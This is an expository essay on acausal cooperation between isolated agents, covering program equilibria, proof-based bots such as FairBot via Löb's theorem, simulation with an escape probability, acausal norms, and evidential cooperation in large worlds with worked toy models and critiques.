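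Even if the regress could end, the rule wouldn't determine the outcome. When two players each share if and only if the other would, both sharing and neither sharing are consistent with the rule, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. A solution has to stop the regress and also arrive at the better outcome.

### Comparing source code

The first solution avoids simulation. Instead of choosing actions, the players submit computer programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its further formalisation to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

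Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

Programs of this kind can support many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's general theorem that an equilibrium exists for any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. For A and B that minimum is 1. B could therefore always help while A helps only 60% of the time, which gives A 3.4 and B 1.8. B would accept this if the alternative were mutual defection. The theorem doesn't determine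 which of these bargains the players will reach.

This method fails unless the programs' texts match exactly. Two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if identical, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other as "if different, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but isolated civilisations can't, and they wouldn't share a programming language.

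### Proving that the other will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of comparing texts. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

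Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is harder to see than what FairBot does against a program that always cooperates or always defects, because each FairBot's choice seems to depend on the other's. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics a version of the question of what two FairBots do, and around 95% wrongly expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

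Let a stand for "A's FairBot cooperates" and b for "B's FairBot cooperates", and let □ mean "it is provable that". The proof runs as follows:

1. From the two programs' code, □a → b and □b → a.
2. A proof of "a and b" contains a proof of each part, so □(a and b) → (□a and □b).
3. Together these give □(a and b) → (a and b).
4. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. It can therefore prove "a and b".

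Both searches find this proof, so both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain in words how Löb's theorem avoids the regress by replacing an endless stack of simulations with a single sentence that refers to itself. The sentence is "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Suppose the agents verify it. They can then also verify that they will cooperate, because this follows from the sentence. They are built to cooperate when they verify this, so they do. The sentence is therefore true. This argument itself verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

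The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because the same reasoning now makes the expectation of defection self-fulfilling.

FairBot also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and their PrudentBot avoids it by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. If B made sculptures regardless of what A did, a PrudentBot-like A would grow no reefs in return and get 4 instead of 3.

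These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots cooperate when each searches proofs of up to k characters. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. With an efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which it does here because f(k) = k.

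The programs can have different designs and search limits, provided each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked the theory of such bounded programs in the proof-checking language Lean.

Searching can still take a long time. If a program goes through possible proofs in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, so programmers can put the right proof first and the search will end almost at once. But the programmers have to know which proof that is, which is harder the more the two programs differ. The cooperation must also be *legible*, meaning that the other program can verify it within its limits. A partner who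 would reciprocate gets no help if its reasoning is too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be a common problem, since it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network.

### Simulating with a way out

The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) also uses simulation, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the simulated opponent does.

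Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program draws a random number and, based on the result, simulates B. The simulated B makes its own draw and simulates A, and this second A draws a number that makes it cooperate outright. The simulated B copies that move, so A cooperates too. Every chain of simulations eventually ends with a program that cooperates outright, after (1 − ε)/ε = 9 simulations on average, and each earlier program in the chain copies the move of the one it simulated. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move.

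If B never helps, A's program still helps B 10% of the time. B then gets 1.3 on average, far less than the 3 it would get by submitting the same program as A. A gets 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would get by never helping. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

Simulation works with opponents whose code is too complicated for proofs, but it can run forever with more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without such a sequence, simulation can't reach every equilibrium that comparing source code can, and isolated civilisations have no way to send each other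 one.

A program that uses proof can cooperate with one that uses simulation. Oesterheld described the simplest case to Filan. A's program either cooperates outright or simulates B's program and copies its choice. B's program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, A's will too. That proof exists because of how A's program works, so B's program finds it and cooperates, and A's program cooperates as well. Two civilisations that arrived at different methods could therefore still cooperate, provided each could examine the other's program.

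### Without the partner's code

All three results assume that each program receives the other's actual code. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange "notably artificial", and say their theorems do not show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Analysing a program can be difficult even with its code. In a 2013 tournament that Glass recounts, programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

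We usually know people and organisations through descriptions based on observation, and Glass tested whether cooperation can rest on such descriptions. In his game, each player writes its strategy in ordinary language, and a language model reads both texts and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money with the second. Of nine strategies in the first tournament, the one that shared only with players who would share with it scored highest. Always sharing came eighth and never sharing came last. Players can therefore cooperate without reading each other's code, but Glass's players could still read an accurate description of each opponent.

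Isolated civilisations have neither each other's code nor a description of it. Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. If these probabilities are the same whatever the other player submits, the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when the probabilities revealed more about the other program. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons would seem to have no such information, because nothing one decides can change what the other observes.

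When B's program reads A's code, A's choice of code affects what B does, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit a cooperative program. Without the exchange of code, that reason disappears, because A could replace its program with one that defects and nothing in B's region would change. EDT and FDT can still give A a reason to cooperate, but only if B predicts A accurately, and B must base its prediction on general knowledge about which civilisations exist and how they think.

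The usual reply to the temptation to cheat, that the other agent would foresee it, faces the same difficulty. Suppose A lets B conclude that A will grow reefs, then makes a sculpture instead. If B had A's code, it would have found the step where A backs out, and no proof of A's cooperation would exist. If B had only a general theory of civilisations, it might easily have missed that step.

### Too many possible partners

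Sceptics object that there are far too many possible partners to model. As civilisations become more complex, the number of possible sets of goals may grow much faster than anyone's ability to consider them. If civilisations differed in 300 independent yes-or-no respects, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ kinds, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

A doesn't need to model every kind of civilisation, but the partners it chooses must also choose A. If each civilisation can model a million kinds and picks them at random, the chance that B picks A's kind is less than one in 10⁸⁴. A universe large enough to contain every kind wouldn't help much, because B would still have no reason to single out A.

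Partners may also want opposite things. For every civilisation that would reward A for growing reefs, there may be another that would reward it for leaving the sea floor bare. Critics of Pascal's wager raise a similar problem when they argue that if one god might reward belief, others might punish it. A needs some reason to think that one group is larger or more likely to reciprocate.

These calculations treat all kinds of civilisation as equally likely, which they surely aren't. Evolution, scarcity and the demands of large-scale organisation might make a few kinds far more common than the rest, and the search would then be much easier.

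### A science of civilisations

The researcher Richard Ngo proposes in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* that civilisations would create a science of how other civilisations develop. He calls it psychohistory, after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Its practitioners would sort civilisations into broad clusters by what they value and how able and willing they are to trade acausally. They would then work out what deals the clusters would make if they could negotiate.

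In Ngo's toy example, only two kinds of civilisation last. One cares above all about happiness, and many of its people live in virtual worlds they believe are real. The other cares above all about truth, and many of its people live unhappy, ascetic lives. The first could let its people understand their situation without making them much less happy, and presumably the second could make its people happier without sacrificing much truth. Each would gain if both did so. Each needs to know only that the other kind is common, not anything about a particular partner.

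Ngo accepts that this would work only if civilisations drew up similar "maps" of which kinds of civilisation exist. Simple, powerful theories would make that more likely, and he expects many civilisations to make themselves easy to predict so that others will include them. He expects the best partners to be neither too similar to us nor too alien, since very similar ones would already be doing most of what we want.

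The proposal would greatly reduce the number of partners to consider, but there is little evidence that the clusters exist. We have observed only one civilisation, our own, and it is still developing. Ngo suggests testing theories by running simulations and by studying any aliens we meet. However, simulations would partly reflect the assumptions built into them, and aliens we could meet may not be typical of those we can't. He points to evolution and economics, where a few principles explain a great deal, but admits that economics is far from reliably predicting new large-scale events.

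A commenter on Ngo's post, drawing on an argument by Sylvester Kollin, objects that real agents can't do the calculations FDT requires and have to approximate them. Unless the agents are exact copies, they will almost certainly approximate differently, so one agent's decision wouldn't determine another's. FDT already has this difficulty with near copies, and it is less serious for EDT.

Clusters create another problem for both theories. Suppose B predicts from its map that 60% of civilisations in A's cluster will grow reefs, so it makes sculptures. If A alone decided not to grow any, the 60% would hardly change, and A would still receive B's help. A's choice therefore matters only as evidence of what the rest of its cluster will do. A can use prediction to learn which values to help, but its reason for helping has to come from its similarity to others in its cluster, which is the basis of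 ECL.

### Norms instead of deals

Critch has proposed a different answer to the problem of numbers, called "acausal normalcy". He thinks stories about pairs of civilisations simulating each other are misleading, partly because arguments and proofs take much less computation than simulations. He also thinks a civilisation would do better to work out what civilisations in general would value and do that, so that many of them reciprocate at once. Civilisations can help to settle the general standards, for instance by refusing certain trades. He expects the result to resemble a set of simple, widely acceptable norms more than a market, and thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

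If enough civilisations follow the norm, even a very weak correlation with each of them can justify what A gives up, for the same reason as in the evidentialist's wager.

Critch also uses a result called Payor's lemma to suggest how a norm could sustain itself without a regress. Let x be the statement that everyone upholds the norm. Suppose each civilisation will uphold the norm if it proves this condition: if x is provable, then x is true. A proof of x would also prove the condition, because the condition follows from x. So if x were provable, everyone could prove the condition and would uphold the norm, making x true. This argument proves the condition, so everyone upholds the norm. The proof takes six lines and is simpler than that of Löb's theorem.

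However, the lemma works for any x, including a norm that everyone would be better off without, so it doesn't explain why civilisations would converge on one norm rather than another. Critch argues that some norms are easier to arrive at independently. His main candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. These boundaries exist whoever is looking, so anyone thinking about a norm that concerns them can expect others to think of it too. He also argues that most existing species want to continue existing, so they are unlikely to settle on norms that forbid it.

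One critic asked why civilisations wouldn't combine their goals into a single utility function and all pursue that. Critch replied that they would first need rules for combining them. Some might exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share, and different formulas for adding or multiplying utilities give different results. He takes this as evidence that norms about boundaries are more basic than any combined goal. It may equally be evidence that agreeing on norms is hard, since civilisations that can't agree on a formula may not agree on boundaries either.

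Some of Critch's norms would also make little difference between isolated regions. One requires aliens to obtain our consent before visiting Earth, but civilisations beyond the horizon can't visit anyway. Such norms could still matter if they governed what happens within each region, either how a civilisation treats its own inhabitants or whether it creates copies of another civilisation's people. A would gain from B's compliance only if A cared what happened to the people affected.

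Critch doesn't claim that such norms are compelling enough for everyone to follow them. He notes that humans often treat one another badly even where the norms are familiar. A civilisation might recognise a norm and still hope to benefit from others' compliance without complying itself, just as A could with B's map. And if norms replace individual deals, many of the gains from those deals are lost. Civilisations everywhere might come to value consent, but few would independently arrive at a norm of making glass sculptures. To get those from B, A would again have to search for a particular kind of partner.

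## Cooperation through similarity in a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL, formerly abbreviated MSR) doesn't require an agent to search for a particular partner. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Lukas Gloor explains that an agent's own decision already serves as a simulation of agents who reason like it, so it doesn't have to simulate anyone else. Humans could therefore in principle cooperate this way today, without special technology. But ECL also needs the stronger assumption that an agent's decision is evidence about the decisions of agents who reason like it but want different things.

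### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld argues from four main premises: the universe is very large, many agents in it think about dilemmas like A's in much the same way as A does, these agents don't all want the same things, and they care about what happens in regions they can never reach. If A decides to promote other agents' values wherever this requires little sacrifice, its decision is evidence that similar agents elsewhere decide likewise, and some of them will be well placed to promote A's values.

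In one of his examples, a woman who cares only about suffering lives in a world that has almost none left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to people with her values, or build a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such a society. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a fascinating world full of misery, and could relieve that misery with little loss to the art. Each would normally ignore the chance to serve the other's values, but if they reason alike, each has reason to take it.

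An agent doesn't have to be sure that the universe is large. Someone who gives that a probability of one half should still plan mostly for the large universe, because her decision is evidence about so many more choices there. (An average utilitarian may have to reason the other way, since one civilisation makes more difference to the average in a small universe.)

As in the evidentialist's wager, weak correlations are enough to give A a reason to cooperate if there are many agents. If A's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, A should expect 10 million more cooperators. A's reason for helping is the same even if that billion is only 0.01% of all agents and the rest benefit from A's help without giving any.

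This can look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Oesterheld answers that when there are many tiny, nearly independent probabilities, some of the outcomes are almost certain to occur. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This answer works for independent probabilities, but, as Oesterheld acknowledges, it doesn't cover doubts that apply to every agent at once. If EDT and similar theories are mistaken, or if choices don't correlate between agents with different values, A has no reason to expect any of the 10 million, however large the universe is.

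The third premise would fail if everyone who accepted the right decision theory also came to share values, because they would then have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that decision theories concern how to pursue goals, whatever the goals are. He imagines twenty pure sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing someone. If their choices are correlated, each gets more hours by cooperating, so cooperation is rational for them, although it would be morally better if they all defected. Real people also combine similar decision theories with different values. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but disagree considerably about what is good.

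Caring about distant regions isn't enough either, since others must be able to do something about what the agent wants there. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who reason much as we do but care only about other Namuhs. We can't help them, because their bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We also can't do much for a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value proving a theorem only the first time, because they will already have proved anything we could offer. People who live by moral rules are easier to include than one might expect. Someone who refuses to lie, for example, often wants other people to lie less too, and a distant civilisation can help with that.

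### Who helps whom

A and B help each other in the sculptures and reefs example, but ECL doesn't require help to be mutual. Oesterheld imagines six people in a circle, each of whom can either add $5 to the next person's payoff or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped her. But if all six reason alike, someone who gives the $5 can expect the person before her to do the same, so she ends up with $5 instead of $2. If they played repeatedly, rewards and punishments could also support cooperation, but a reward would have to travel around the whole circle, and one careless player could stop it. Correlation between neighbours works equally well in a circle of any size.

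Cooperation works even in a long line, where each person can help only people further down and those people can never repay her. Nobody knows her place in the line, but each person probably has someone before her, so she should still pass on the $5. Cooperation can collapse if the players learn their places. The first person keeps the $2 because nobody is before her. The second can work this out, so she keeps her $2 as well, and so on down the line. Players who follow updateless decision theory (UDT) would still cooperate, as they would in the postal worker's game. A civilisation that knew that nobody could ever help its values would be in the first person's position.

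The same reasoning applies to universes that differ in kind. Luca, another of Oesterheld's characters, thinks that computation alone can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. Their inhabitants may care what happens in his. Luca can help them, but they can't help him. If he does help them, that is still evidence that other agents, whom he can't help, will do something for his values. Similarly, A can help whichever values it is best placed to help and leave the sculptures to agents who are good at making them.

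Agent A can safely exclude agents who never cooperate because of similarity, since every agent who does can adopt the same rule without being excluded. Narrower rules are risky. If A helps only agents who could help it in return, similar agents will probably do the same, and A will lose help from agents it can't help. An agent also can't exempt himself from cooperating. Dennis would like everybody to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead Dana to a rule that exempts her instead.

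In ECL, a civilisation can't gain by seeming more helpful than it is, as it might in ordinary cooperation, because the other civilisations can't observe it. If it only pretends to help, that is evidence that similar civilisations are only pretending to help it.

### Counting the gains and losses

Oesterheld's simplest calculation involves n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated and whose goals are unrelated. Each can produce either a benefit of x for its own values or a benefit of y for each of k randomly chosen cooperators. If all of them help, each agent has a k/n chance of being picked by any given helper, so it expects to receive n × (k/n) × y = ky. Helping is better when ky > x, so each agent should do whatever produces more benefit for cooperators as a group, without giving its own values any priority.

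That calculation leaves out agents who share A's values. If A grows reefs, it has evidence that reef-lovers are making sculptures, which is good news. But it also has evidence that other sculpture-lovers are growing reefs instead of making sculptures, which is bad news. Treutlein gives a formula that includes both. Let α be a plan that specifies what each type of agent does, where a type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. The expected utility of the plan for an agent of type t is

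EU(t, α) = u(t, t, α) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t, α).

Here n is the number of agents, each in its own region, and u(t, t, α) is what our agent produces for its own values in its own region. The sum runs over every type t′, including t itself. The probability our agent assigns to any given other agent being of type t′ is p(t′ | t), and u(t′, t, α) is how much an agent of that type does for t's values under the plan.

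Suppose A thinks each of a million other agents is equally likely to want sculptures or reefs. If everyone works for their own values, sculpture-lovers produce 1 for A's values and reef-lovers produce 0:

1 + 1,000,000 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 500,001.

If everyone helps the other type, sculpture-lovers produce 0 for A's values and reef-lovers produce 3:

0 + 1,000,000 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 3) = 1,500,000.

What A makes in its own region accounts for 1 of the 500,001. That term stays the same size however many agents there are, while the rest grows in proportion to their number, so in a large universe A can ignore it. (With only one other agent it matters a great deal, and the two plans tie at 1.5.)

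Without that term, a compromise plan β is better for type t than plan α if

Σ p(t′ | t) × [u(t′, t, β) − u(t′, t, α)] > p(t | t) × [u(t, t, α) − u(t, t, β)],

where the sum now covers only the types other than t. The left side is what those types add by cooperating, and the right side is what agents of type t stop producing for themselves. For A, this comes to ½ × 3 > ½ × 1. A would still gain as long as it gave reef-lovers a probability of more than one quarter. If A were certain that everyone else wanted sculptures, the left side would be zero and there would be no trade.

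The formula assumes that contributions from different regions add up. This suits a total utilitarian, but not an average utilitarian or someone who wants a theorem proved somewhere and sees no value in a second proof. The formula also compares plans that everyone follows, whereas A's choice only makes it somewhat more likely that others follow the same plan. Treutlein argues that the probabilities p(t′ | t) can account for uncertainty about how similar the others are.

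A toy model shows what happens if A's choice is better evidence about agents who share its values than about those who don't. The numbers are invented, with twice the correlation for sculpture-lovers:

| | Other sculpture-lovers | Reef-lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Increase in each one's probability of helping if A helps | 0.2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
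| Extra helpers A should expect | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Effect of each extra helper on A's values | −1 | +3 |
| Total effect on A's values | −2,000 | +3,000 |

A gains 3,000 sculptures from the reef-lovers if it helps, compared with 2,001 if it works for itself (2,000 from the other sculpture-lovers and one of its own). Cooperation therefore yields about 1.5 times as many sculptures.

If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, the comparison would be 30 against 21, and A should still help. With large and equal groups, only the ratio matters: A should help if its correlation with reef-lovers is more than a third of its correlation with sculpture-lovers. (If B were the only other agent, A's own sculpture would matter again, and the threshold would be the one for two players.)

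Cooperation can be just as worthwhile for agents with rare values. Suppose only one agent in a hundred wants sculptures, and every helper divides its effort among all values according to how many agents hold them. Sculptures then get only a hundredth of each helper's effort. But cooperation also diverts far fewer agents who would otherwise work only on sculptures, and an agent that wants sculptures still gets about 1.5 times as much of what it values as it would without cooperation.

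The result depends on the ratio of correlations, which nobody has measured. If A's choice were ten times better evidence about sculpture-lovers than about reef-lovers, cooperation would lose more than three times as much of what A values as it gained, however large the universe was.

### Working out what distant agents want

A can't ask the other agents what they want, but it can look for evidence in the values of its own people and in the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. Oesterheld suggests combining the two by starting from what humans care about and asking which of those concerns evolution would tend to produce elsewhere. Few aliens will care about the United States or the Bible, but many probably care about the welfare of at least some others, because cooperation helps social species survive.

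When we cooperate with distant civilisations, only their wishes for distant places matter. Someone may favour legal cannabis and still be upset to find their daughter smoking it, and a distant civilisation can act only on the first of these attitudes. Psychologists find that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in space or time, which may affect what they value there. In a 2013 study that Oesterheld describes, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after various changes, such as looser abortion laws or success against climate change. Participants supported a change mainly if they thought it would make people more caring and moral, and gave less weight to its expected effects on crime, poverty or technology. If aliens have similar attitudes, we could help them by becoming kinder. Oesterheld treats this as tentative, since participants may have taken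 kindness as a sign of general welfare, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate. A much bigger problem is that aliens may not share the attitudes of human survey participants.

A also needs to know about cooperators in particular, whose values may be unusual. In member surveys of LessWrong, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take two by about ten to one. They were overwhelmingly liberal and more concerned about animals than most people in Western countries. These results may reflect who joined one forum more than who accepts ECL. Oesterheld compares them to the computer users of 1970, who were very different from computer users now.

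The guesses about other agents' values may not have to be very accurate. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a mind with all of them except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A near miss would benefit nobody if the values that agents hold lie in small, isolated clusters, but if they fill a continuous range, it would benefit someone with slightly different values. A continuous range would help ECL much more than it would help a trade with one chosen partner, because A doesn't mind which cooperators it benefits.

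Agents can also be mistaken about what they want. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water that she doesn't know is poisoned, it seems right to act on what she would want if she knew. But this reasoning is easy to abuse. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, is tempted to think that environmentalists would share his view if they knew more biology, while they might think he would share theirs if he spent more time in the mountains. If both acted on these beliefs, neither would help the other. He suggests correcting people's values only in ways they would accept, and admits that finding out what distant agents would accept is very difficult.

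### Rules of thumb

An ideal cooperator would maximize a suitably weighted sum of all cooperators' utilities in its own region. No human could do this, so in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* Gloor proposes simpler rules, which he calls cooperation heuristics. One is to help other cooperators' values when you can do a lot for them with little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains of your own.

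Gloor's fuller procedure starts with values that people on Earth hold. You weight each value by how many of its supporters take ECL seriously and how influential those supporters are, then even out the weights to allow for accidents of history. You ask the supporters what would help most, look for projects that serve several values at once, and concentrate on whatever you are unusually good at. To keep rare values from being neglected, you might also pick one at random each month and spend an hour thinking about how to help it. Gloor doesn't think including more values is always better, because each addition takes attention from the others. The toy model partly supports this, since making both groups ten times larger barely changes how the two options compare.

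The main danger is what he calls superrationalizing, or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. Imagine most cooperators favour projects that help Straightforwardists, while Complicatedists have unusual needs. A Straightforwardist might decide that backing whatever most people favour is good enough. That rule appeals to her because it suits her values, so she can't expect Complicatedists to adopt it. A Complicatedist can make the opposite mistake by working only on popular projects and trusting someone else to look after unusual values like his. If even he doesn't look for neglected values, he has little reason to think others do.

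### Practical implications

Some of the advice is to promote ordinary cooperation. Suppose two groups on Earth face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. A bystander who cares about neither group would usually stay out of it. But Oesterheld argues that if both groups' values are common among cooperators elsewhere, the bystander should care about their total payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She then has a reason to persuade each group to cooperate, even though neither will do anything for her.

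ECL also weakens the case for trying to win people over to your values. If you spend money persuading people to care more about suffering and less about nature, that is evidence that nature-lovers on other planets are funding the reverse. Both sides would do better to fund something they agree on. Oesterheld's other suggestions include encouraging moral reflection, doing more research on ECL and spreading the idea. He also thinks it may be especially valuable to ensure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory, because they would be better than we are at working out what distant agents want.

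In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden tries to estimate roughly how large such effects are. He writes for people with what he calls universe-wide values, who would judge an action mostly by its effects on distant regions if it influenced enough of them. Some people who think about the long-term future focus on making it very good, and others focus on preventing a very bad one. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He concludes that each camp should give the other's values at least 10% of the weight it gives its own.

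Preventing suffering may deserve extra weight because more agents care about it. In Finnveden's illustration, if ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your vision of a good future, but your choices correlate half as strongly with theirs, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable. He says he has thought about this implication less than any other on his list.

Other effects are smaller than they first appear. If ECL gives us reason to care about alien values, human extinction seems less bad, because aliens might settle the space we would have used. Finnveden estimates that they would leave about a third of it empty, and that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that intelligence would not evolve on Earth again, so on average only about a tenth of the space would go unused. Even so, he doubts that ECL could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more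 than half, because he would be surprised if it led us to give typical alien values more than half the weight of our own.

He expects ECL to matter more for how future AI systems treat other civilisations. If AI is misaligned, meaning that its values differ greatly from those its makers intended, ECL might make work on this 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. He is less sure whether we should also promote the values of distant misaligned AIs, because their minds and situations may be too unlike ours for our choices to be evidence about theirs. He calls all of this speculative and isn't particularly confident in any single claim.

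Few people work on these questions. CLR or its predecessor carried out much of the research, but CLR's *Overview* of it states that ECL is not currently one of the group's priorities. The *Overview* doesn't explain why. A research group can set a topic aside because it looks mistaken or because other work seems more urgent, so this is weak evidence against the argument.

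## How far correlation reaches between agents with different values

ECL needs agents who reason alike but want different things, and such agents may be hard to find. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) lists possible partners from most to least similar: a copy of you in different-coloured shoes, a copy made a day ago, a copy made a year ago, an identical twin, a random human, a random intelligent animal from anywhere in the universe, and any intelligent being, including artificial ones. Your choice is the strongest evidence of what the recent copies will do, but they share nearly all your values, so you have little to trade with them. A random alien probably wants other things, but your choice may be almost no evidence of what it will do.

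### The turning point

The 1.5-times gain in the previous section comes from a toy model by Chi and Aldred. In their version, 1% of a million agents share your values. Each agent can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth of value that it spreads evenly across all the agents. Your choice makes each agent with other values 0.1 percentage points more likely to choose the same way. The table varies this increase for agents who share your values.

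| Correlation with like-valued agents, compared with others | Value to you of working for your own values | Value to you of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $11 | $30 |
| 2 times as strong | $21 | $30 |
| 3 times as strong | $31 | $31 |
| 5 times as strong | $51 | $31 |
| 10 times as strong | $101 | $33 |

The second row is Chi and Aldred's own example. The turning point is a ratio of about three, as with the sculptures and reefs. The turning point would be about eleven if helpers could produce $10 worth, and barely above one if they could produce only $1.20 worth. Someone who expects a high ratio can therefore still have reason to help when helping does much good for a small sacrifice.

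The model averages correlation over all like-valued agents, and a few exact copies, who always choose as you do, can dominate that average. If one like-valued agent in 500 were an exact copy, and your choice were no more evidence about the other 499 than about strangers, the average would be three times the figure for strangers. No agent with different values can be an exact copy, so copies raise only the average for like-valued agents. In ordinary space, exact copies must be far rarer than one in 500. Everett branches that separated from ours a moment ago would contain very many near-copies, so someone who counts them should expect a higher ratio.

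### Reasons to expect wide correlation

Oesterheld's case for ECL mostly relies on agents with different values sharing a decision theory, as some people on Earth do. Chi and Aldred add that good reasoning should converge. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, capable agents should approach it whatever their values, and even if there isn't, successful agents should reason in similarly effective ways. Some of them would then cooperate with a twin, generalise from that case and arrive at something like ECL. They acknowledge that others dispute this argument.

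Civilisations seem more likely to converge on arithmetic or engineering than on ECL. A civilisation would struggle to feed itself without arithmetic, but it can ignore regions beyond its horizon without losing anything it needs to survive. Selection could favour ECL only indirectly, by favouring general habits of reasoning that happen to lead to it.

Distant agents will also have different options from ours, so it may be unclear what making "the same choice" would mean. Chi and Aldred illustrate their answer with three agents:

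- Agent A can keep $1, or clap her hands to give B $4.
- Agent B can keep $1, or whirr its antenna to give C $5.
- Agent C can keep $2, or stamp its wheel to give A $7.

Each agent can describe its choice as keeping or giving, even though clapping and stamping a wheel have nothing in common as actions. If they all describe it this way and know that they reason alike, A's decision to give is evidence that C gives too, so she should then expect $7 instead of $1. Civilisations could likewise see themselves as facing the same abstract choice of whether to adopt a policy of cooperating with others who reason this way. They could then carry out the policy in completely different ways.

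This shows that different actions don't have to prevent correlation. It doesn't show that the correlation exists, because the example starts with three agents who know they reason alike. Chi and Aldred suggest imagining them as copies of one language model with almost identical instructions. The agents must also base their decisions on the abstract description. If C focused more on giving up $2, while A would give up only $1, A could infer less about C's choice from her own.

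### The shared-origin objection

The researcher Jim Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. He wrote his critique in 2023 and published it in 2025, warning that it might no longer reflect his views.

Buhler argues that two agents' choices are correlated only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. When two agents meet these conditions, he thinks the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. But a common origin also shapes what agents value, so the agents whose choices correlate with yours will tend to share your values and won't be a representative sample of everyone who accepts ECL.

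Buhler imagines Alice, after lunch, playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against herself before lunch, and another against a superrational agent chosen at random from the multiverse. Her choice is surely better evidence about her earlier self's choice than about the other agent's. Buhler compares this to animals, which are probably related if they look and behave exactly alike, because unrelated species seldom evolve such close similarities.

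Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same solution when a problem has few good ones, as octopuses and vertebrates did with camera-like eyes. If there are few good ways to think about one-shot dilemmas, unrelated agents might converge on them too. The lunch example also concerns the most similar agent available to Alice, whereas the turning point depends on averages. Buhler gives a good reason to expect a ratio above one, but his argument doesn't establish whether it is above three.

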